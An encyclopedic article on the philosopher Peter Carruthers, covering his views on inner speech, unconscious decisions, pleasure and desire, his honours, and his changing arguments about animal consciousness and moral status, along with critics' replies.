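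Most philosophers think the mind has a central arena where beliefs and decisions affect one another directly. Carruthers thinks the only such arena is the sensory one. If I say to myself "I'll stop smoking", that sentence isn't the decision, because a decision settles what I will do, and the sentence will change nothing unless I also understand it and intend to act on it. In 1996 he argued that the silent sentence was part of the thought itself. He now treats it as an effect of an unconscious thought, and he concludes that nobody ever makes a conscious decision.

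Carruthers uses the example of a cocktail party to explain what determines the next item in the stream of consciousness. You are talking to one group when somebody across the room says your name, and you hear it without having chosen to listen. Your name catches your attention over everything else competing for it because it matters to you. Memories and ideas compete for your attention in the same way all day.

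Carruthers allows that concepts can be bound into images, so that we hear meaning in a sentence and not just noise. Rey finds this highly problematic. One may also wonder why a judgement cannot be broadcast along with a sound if a concept can. Carruthers would answer that only the content is broadcast. The sentence "the bank is shut" can be broadcast whether I believe it, fear it or am rehearsing a line in a play.

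### Pleasure, desire and action

In his two latest books Carruthers turns to what moves people to act. In *Human Motives* (2024) he argues against the old suspicion that everyone is selfish at bottom. The science of decision-making seems to support that suspicion, since people appear to choose by imagining the outcomes and noticing how pleasant or unpleasant each one seems. Carruthers accepts this account of choice, but he argues that pleasure represents things as good for us, much as a colour experience represents a surface, and isn't simply a feeling we try to get. The good in question is biological, though we don't think of it in those terms. On this view, a mother who is pleased at the thought of her child recovering sees the recovery as good, and isn't using it to get a pleasant feeling for herself.

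He develops the point in *Pleasure and Desire*, one of his series of Brains blog posts about *Explaining our Actions* (2025). Carruthers argues that to desire something is to imagine it with pleasure already built in. This reverses the definition given by many philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Christine Korsgaard, who say a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. Their definition doesn't fit the pleasure of finishing a tedious job, which people rarely want to prolong. On Carruthers's view, desires can be mistaken, as beliefs can, when they misrepresent how good something is. This is harder to accept where biology and people's considered values diverge. A couple who are happy never to have had children don't seem to be making a mistake, even if evolution would have favoured having them.

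*Explaining our Actions* is a broader attack on the idea that we act because of what we believe and want. Carruthers writes in *Which actions?* that a professional tennis player begins his stroke before he is conscious of the ball's path, though he may say that he saw heavy topspin coming to his forehand and decided to hit the ball down the line. Habits, skilled movements and running from a sudden threat are similar. We overlook how common such actions are because our mindreading faculty supplies reasons for them afterwards. This applies the argument of *The Opacity of Mind* to behaviour.

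In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers follows the philosopher Keith Frankish in arguing that what seems to be a belief formed by deliberate thought is often an intention. When a juror weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty, most philosophers would say she has formed a belief. On Carruthers's view, she has often committed herself to thinking and acting as if he were guilty. He agrees with the common-sense view that intentions are distinct from both beliefs and desires, and he thinks the common-sense view of willpower is partly right. In *The Will* he explains that teenagers find it easier to keep to long-term goals as the front of the brain matures, though much apparent willpower is skill at avoiding temptation, for instance by looking away.

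In a short piece about the book, Carruthers concludes that the standard techniques of philosophers are "completely bankrupt", meaning their reliance on common sense, introspection, the analysis of language and imaginary cases. His own examples don't all support this. He credits the idea about the juror to another philosopher, and a reader of the blog, Navid Rashidian, pointed out that Mark Schroeder had reached a similar view of belief by armchair reflection. The example of the tennis player supports him better, since nobody could have found out by reflection when the player's stroke began.

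### Honours

Maryland made Carruthers a Distinguished University Professor in June 2018. The title is the university's highest academic honour for tenured faculty and recognises excellence and influence on the recipient's field. A committee of at least five current holders chooses recipients.

In the same year he gave the American Philosophical Association's Romanell Lecture in San Diego. The lectureship is an award for work on philosophical naturalism, which treats philosophy as continuous with science. The award, which his college calls the Romanell Prize, came with $1,200. The selection committee praised his close engagement with research on the mind and his readiness to challenge its basic assumptions, according to the association's *Peter Carruthers to Give the 2017–2018 Romanell Lecture* (2017).

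The National Science Foundation gave him a Scholars' Award in February 2022 for the project that became *Human Motives* (University of Maryland, *Peter Carruthers wins NSF Scholar's Award*, 2022). In March 2025 he gave the Rudolf Carnap Lectures at the Ruhr University in Bochum, an annual series by invited philosophers and scientists, usually on mind, language or science. He spoke on inner speech and self-knowledge, human motives, pleasure and desire, and finally consciousness.

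## Changing views on animals and consciousness, from The Animals Issue to Human and Animal Minds

In 1989 Carruthers held that animals' experiences are not conscious and that their pain deserves no sympathy. By 1999 he thought that even non-conscious pain could deserve sympathy, so it mattered much less which animals are conscious. Since 2017 he has argued that there is no fact of the matter about which animals are conscious.

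### "Brute Experience"

In *Brute Experience*, Carruthers (1989) starts from cases in which people see things without being aware of seeing them. A daydreaming driver steers round a parked lorry and afterwards has no idea it was there. Carruthers, washing up while listening to Schubert, would set a glass neatly between two mugs he hadn't noticed. People with damage to the visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet correctly guess the tilt of a line there or catch a ball thrown from that side. Carruthers argues that such experiences guide behaviour but feel like nothing, so an animal's skilful use of its eyes doesn't show that there is anything it is like to be that animal.

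Carruthers proposed that an experience is conscious if it is available to conscious thought, and that a thought is conscious if the thinker can think about it, for instance by noticing that it was hasty. The driver had no such thoughts about the lorry. Carruthers assumed that nobody would seriously credit dogs, cats, sheep, cattle, pigs or chickens with thoughts about their own thoughts. He concluded that all their experiences, including their pains, are non-conscious.

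Carruthers drew his moral conclusion from an imagined case, in which a woman called Mary is never conscious of pain in her legs. If somebody sticks pins in her feet, she grimaces, groans and tries to make them stop, but she sincerely says that she feels nothing. When she twists an ankle, she asks for help to stop grinding her teeth, not for a painkiller. Carruthers thought that if a doctor who knew this found her among the injured at an accident, screaming louder than anyone, the doctor should treat the others first, since Mary isn't suffering. He thought the same of animals, and called it "morally objectionable" to spend money on relieving their pain, or to campaign against efficient farming methods because of it, when the effort could go to human beings.

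The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mary can tell the doctor that she feels nothing, which a dog cannot do, and apart from her legs she has an ordinary conscious life.

Carruthers saw that the argument also applies to babies. He accepted that their pains are non-conscious too, but said that we should keep sympathising with them because our attitudes affect the people they will become. He compared this with the way parents help infants learn to speak by talking to them as if they could understand. But this gives no reason to sympathise with a baby who will die within days, or with someone too severely disabled ever to think about her own thoughts.

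### Contractualism in *The Animals Issue*

In a note to the 1989 article, Carruthers mentioned contractualism, the moral theory that rules are right if rational agents could agree on them, or could not reasonably reject them. Some versions would also deny that animals matter morally. He considered his argument more fundamental, because "even contractualists should find a place for compassion". Three years later he made contractualism the basis of *The Animals Issue*.

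Carruthers drew on two versions of contractualism. John Rawls imagined people choosing rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position, so that they cannot favour themselves. T. M. Scanlon asked which rules nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for rules to share. Carruthers argued that animals have no direct moral standing under either version, so somebody who hurts a dog does not wrong the dog. On his account, contractualism treats morality as something rational agents construct to govern their dealings with one another, where a rational agent is one who can think about general rules and agree to live by them. The rules protect all such agents because each has a say in them. Animals cannot take part in the agreement, and the people making it have no need to bargain with them.

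Carruthers rejected the suggestions that people behind the veil of ignorance should not know they are human, or that one of them should speak for the animals. He argued that either change would build into the theory the moral belief it was supposed to test. The veil stops rational agents from favouring themselves over other rational agents, and the theory doesn't require it to do more. He still allowed that cruelty to animals can be wrong indirectly, because it can show a cruel character that is likely to affect how someone treats people, and because it distresses people who love animals.

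Infants and people with severe mental disabilities are not rational agents either, so it seems that they should have no direct standing. Carruthers gave two replies. First, there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a forgetful old person and a severely senile one, so a rule that protected only rational agents would invite abuse. The line between humans and animals, by contrast, is clear. Second, people love their children and ageing parents so deeply that they could not live with rules that left these relatives unprotected, and a society with such rules would be unstable. Rational agents would therefore agree to give all human beings the same standing.

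Both replies depend on how other people would behave rather than on anything about the infant. The second is also open to doubt, because several ancient societies let parents abandon newborns and were not obviously less stable for it. Anyone who thinks hurting a baby is wrong because of what it does to the baby will agree with Carruthers's rule but not with his reason for it.

Carruthers had not yet given up his view that animals lack conscious experience. A review in Metapsychology quotes him as writing in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that humans are "unique amongst members of the animal kingdom in possessing conscious mental states". But his contractualist argument doesn't need this claim. It would apply just as well to animals that feel everything we do, so he could change his mind about consciousness without giving up the argument.

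### Higher-order theory and sympathy

According to a higher-order theory, an experience is conscious only if its owner is aware of it or, in Carruthers's version, if it is available to thoughts about it. The owner does not have to actually have these thoughts in Carruthers's version, but does in the rival theory of the philosopher David Rosenthal. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Carruthers (2000) dropped his earlier requirement that the thoughts themselves be conscious.

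Carruthers liked to explain the theory through the discovery that people have two visual systems. One guides the hand's movements from moment to moment and retains information for only about two seconds. The other is slower and informs beliefs and plans. Both carry fine detail about the world, but in humans only the second produces conscious experience. Carruthers explained this by proposing that its percepts are also available to the system we use to think about minds, including our own. He held that what a mental state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. A percept of red that is available to thoughts about experience therefore represents both red and *seeming red*, and the second gives the experience its felt quality. He later called this "dual-content theory".

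In the preface, Carruthers claims to have solved the problem of consciousness. He predicts that most people won't want to know the solution, just as they don't want to read books that debunk the Bermuda Triangle.

On this theory few animals are conscious, because few can think about their own mental states. Researchers were still arguing about whether even chimpanzees could. But Carruthers no longer thought that this settled how much animals matter. In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), he argues that the most basic kind of mental harm is a thwarted desire, not a feeling. He imagines a man called Phenumb, who thinks and talks like anyone else but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds or disappointment when he fails. It still seems bad for Phenumb not to get what he wants. If so, the feeling isn't what makes frustration bad, and an animal whose desires are thwarted can deserve sympathy whether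 or not it feels anything. In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, he extends the argument to suffering, which he thinks can occur without phenomenal consciousness.

Phenumb is conscious in other ways, so the example doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all can be harmed in a way that matters. In a paper on materialism and the moral status of animals, the London philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) points out that similar beings still experience what happens to their projects, even if the experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

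In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers argues that insects and spiders that navigate have beliefs, desires and plans, so we could also sympathize with them when their desires are thwarted. He then asks what principle would let someone grant moral claims to "higher" animals but deny them to a single insect. A contractualist can deny them to both dogs and insects, since neither can make agreements, but few dog owners will like that conclusion.

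In *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (2005), Carruthers turned from ethics to psychology. The philosopher Robert Lurz had argued that we explain human behaviour by conscious experiences, so we have the same reason to attribute them to animals that behave similarly. Carruthers replied by imagining a woman who picks a tomato because of its luscious red colour, and a monkey who does the same. Each sees the red, takes it as a sign of ripeness and wants ripe fruit. The woman's experience is also conscious, but she would have chosen the same tomato if it hadn't been. Carruthers suggested that we may be convinced the monkey's experience must be conscious too because we can only imagine it from the inside, using our own conscious images.

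An anthology reprinted "Brute Experience" with a note on the paper's first page that Carruthers no longer endorsed its theory of consciousness, and no longer agreed that non-conscious pains cannot be "appropriate objects of sympathy". The note did not withdraw the claim that most animals lack conscious experience, which still followed from his theory of 2000.

### From higher-order theory to the global workspace

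He gave up that theory in 2017. *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017) defends simpler theories, which do not appeal to thoughts about experience, against his own criticisms of 2000 and 2005. These theories include global workspace theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when it is globally broadcast.

Carruthers gives his reasons more fully in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019). As Jonathan Simon explains in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers sets four conditions for a theory of consciousness. It must allow that we see more shades than we have concepts for, and that much perception is unconscious. It must make each mental state either conscious or not. It must also explain why people find consciousness so puzzling that they can imagine "zombies", beings physically identical to us but with no felt experience. Carruthers thinks that only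 global workspace theory and his own old theory meet all four conditions. He used to think that global workspace theory failed one of them, but he now prefers it because it is simpler.

That was presumably the condition about zombies. In 2005 Carruthers had objected that availability for belief and planning alone couldn't explain why an experience feels like anything. He now thinks the puzzle comes from a special way we think about our experiences. I can think of my experience of red simply as *this*, without any idea of what the brain is doing, so I can always imagine a brain like mine without *this*. Another review of the book, Michel's *Human and Animal Minds* (2021), summarizes the result as a gap in our understanding, not in nature. If that is right, the second layer of content has nothing left to explain.

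### The argument that there is no fact of the matter

After giving up higher-order theory, Carruthers did not conclude that many animals are conscious after all, even though monkeys and many other creatures broadcast information in their brains.

Carruthers starts from the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Someone coming round from an anaesthetic may hear only an indistinct mumble, but there is definitely something it is like to hear it. In the human brain, too, a signal either crosses the threshold for global broadcasting or it doesn't. Across species, however, broadcasting differs by degrees. *The problem of animal consciousness* (2017), a set of slides for a workshop in New York, lists some of the systems that receive broadcast information in humans, including those for speech, long-term memory, lasting emotion and awareness of one's own mind. An animal may have simpler forms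 of some of these and lack others. This raises the question of how similar to ours its brain must be for its experiences to be conscious.

Carruthers says that nothing settles which other species are conscious. We get the idea of consciousness from our own case, by thinking of an experience as *this*, and that way of thinking doesn't fix a boundary between conscious and unconscious species. One could choose to call an animal's state conscious if it is more like globally broadcast states in humans than like unconscious human perception, but some animal states may not be much like either. He compares this rule to defining red as any shade closer to pure red than to pure blue, which would include shades nobody calls red.

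Carruthers argues in the slides that there is no answer to find about whether such an animal is conscious, though most people will feel that there must be one. He imagines that we know everything about how a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee works, including what it perceives, remembers and wants, and how every system in its brain affects the others. A believer in qualia, special properties of experience over and above anything the brain does, could say that calling the animal conscious adds a further fact. Carruthers thinks there are no qualia, so "nothing 'lights up'" in one animal and stays dark in another. We would only be putting the animal in a category that is "stipulated, not discovered".

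Carruthers explains his second argument in a Brains Blog post, *The Positive Semantic Argument*, by imagining someone who is moving to a new city. She visits a neighbourhood and says, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live!", without being able to say why. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if she would judge it so on seeing it. Similarly, when a person thinks of their own experience as *this*, a monkey has states like it if the person's way of judging, placed in the monkey's mind, would pick them out. But a monkey that could judge its own experiences would have a mind much more like a human one, so this test doesn't answer the question about the monkey as it is.

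### Replies to the argument

Simon rejects the assumption that our use of a concept alone settles what it applies to. Some philosophers think that a word refers to the most natural category that roughly fits its use, whether or not speakers intend it. "Conscious" might then apply to any brain with attention-like networks that coordinate its activities around a shared set of representations, and many animals would qualify. There would be a fact about which category was the right one, even if we didn't know it. Carruthers discusses this category in the book and rejects it because it doesn't explain why we find consciousness puzzling. Simon answers that the word could still refer to it. Carruthers could reply that this works only if one category is clearly more natural than its rivals, and Simon himself mentions another candidate, a kind of short-term memory loop.

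Simon also sees a tension in the all-or-nothing premise. Carruthers says any human mental state is either conscious or not, but later accepts that there is no fact of the matter for infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. Simon suggests limiting the premise to beings that are definitely conscious. Carruthers could accept this without much loss, but he would still have to show that introspection can rule out every kind of indeterminacy, even in adults.

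Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard. We have a strong intuition that consciousness has no degrees, and another that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Carruthers treats the first as beyond challenge and gives up the second. Michel agrees with Birch, and says he would sacrifice the first if he had to give up one. Carruthers can reply that we know about degrees from our own experience, while the second intuition is about creatures whose experience we have never had. He gives a better reply in the New York slides, where he says that even if consciousness itself comes in degrees, animals resemble us in too many different ways to be ranked on a single scale, and nothing marks the zero point. If so, he could give up the premise that consciousness has no degrees and still reach his conclusion.

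Birch's other objection, which is harder to answer in advance, is that scientists may find a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely share, and consciousness may turn out to depend on it. Michel doubts this because it is unclear which features of human broadcasting are essential, or how anyone could test this in animals without already knowing which animals are conscious.

Michel raises another problem. A bee's brain may broadcast information on a small scale, as does the human visual system that guides the hand, which Carruthers regards as unconscious. If there is no fact of the matter about whether the bee is conscious, it is unclear why there is one about this visual system. And if there is no fact about the visual system either, experiments that compare conscious with unconscious perception can't support global workspace theory. Carruthers can reply that an adult human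 is able to think about her experiences as *this*, and can never think in this way about what happens in the visual system that guides her hand. But then one could say that the bee's states also fail this test, and so are definitely not conscious.

Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls Carruthers's position nihilism. He traces it to the way Carruthers combines global workspace theory with an explanation of why consciousness seems puzzling, and argues that Carruthers's project contradicts itself. He takes no side on whether consciousness has degrees. Carruthers can answer that one part of his view identifies conscious states, while the other explains why people resist that identification.

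Barcellos also thinks that scientists can look for signs of consciousness in animals without first choosing a theory. The philosopher Michael Tye had proposed a rule for doing so. When a thorn pricks me, I feel pain and pull away, so if a dog does the same, I should assume that it feels pain too, unless I have reason not to. Carruthers objects that much human behaviour results from unconscious perception, and that we need a theory to know which behaviour does. Barcellos thinks that other approaches, including one of Birch's, can avoid this problem. But even reliable signs of consciousness would be useful only if there were a fact about whether animals are conscious.

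The argument also has consequences for ethics. Birch holds that a creature's interests deserve higher priority if it consciously experiences having them met or frustrated. In one study, octopuses injected with acid groomed the wound, avoided the chamber where they had received the injection, and preferred one where they had received a local anaesthetic. If there is no fact about whether they felt anything, there may be no fact about how much priority their interests deserve, which Birch finds deeply troubling. Carruthers answers in a post for OUPblog that ethics should rest on sympathy instead of empathy. A person can sympathise with an octopus by understanding what it wants and what is going wrong for it, without having to imagine its experience from the inside, as empathy requires.

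Carruthers reached this position in 1999, but it no longer depends on higher-order theory. He doesn't claim to have refuted people who think that only felt pleasure and pain matter, but says they will have to accept that some questions about animals have no answer. Simon was surprised that Carruthers went no further. If scientists should stop asking which brain process is "really" consciousness, it is not obvious why moral philosophers should continue.

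### "Stop Caring About (Phenomenal) Consciousness"

Ruhr University Bochum scheduled the last of Carruthers's 2025 Rudolf Carnap Lectures for 19 March. Its title is almost the same as that of his 2020 paper in *Philosophical Topics*, "Stop caring about consciousness". Birch's charge of a double standard immediately follows that paper in the same volume.

He had used similar words in New York in 2017, when he urged his audience to stop asking whether animals are conscious, "not because they aren't" but because there is no fact of the matter. He thought the question distracted people from finding out how different minds work, and how far minds of each kind matter morally. In 2020 he told a reader of the Brains Blog that the issue had sidetracked much of the philosophy of mind and some of cognitive science. He would rather know how far ahead an animal can plan, or how much it can hold in working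 memory. Once the question of consciousness is set aside, he says, there is as much reason to study the system that guides a monkey's hand as to study global broadcasting in other species, although in humans that system works unconsciously.
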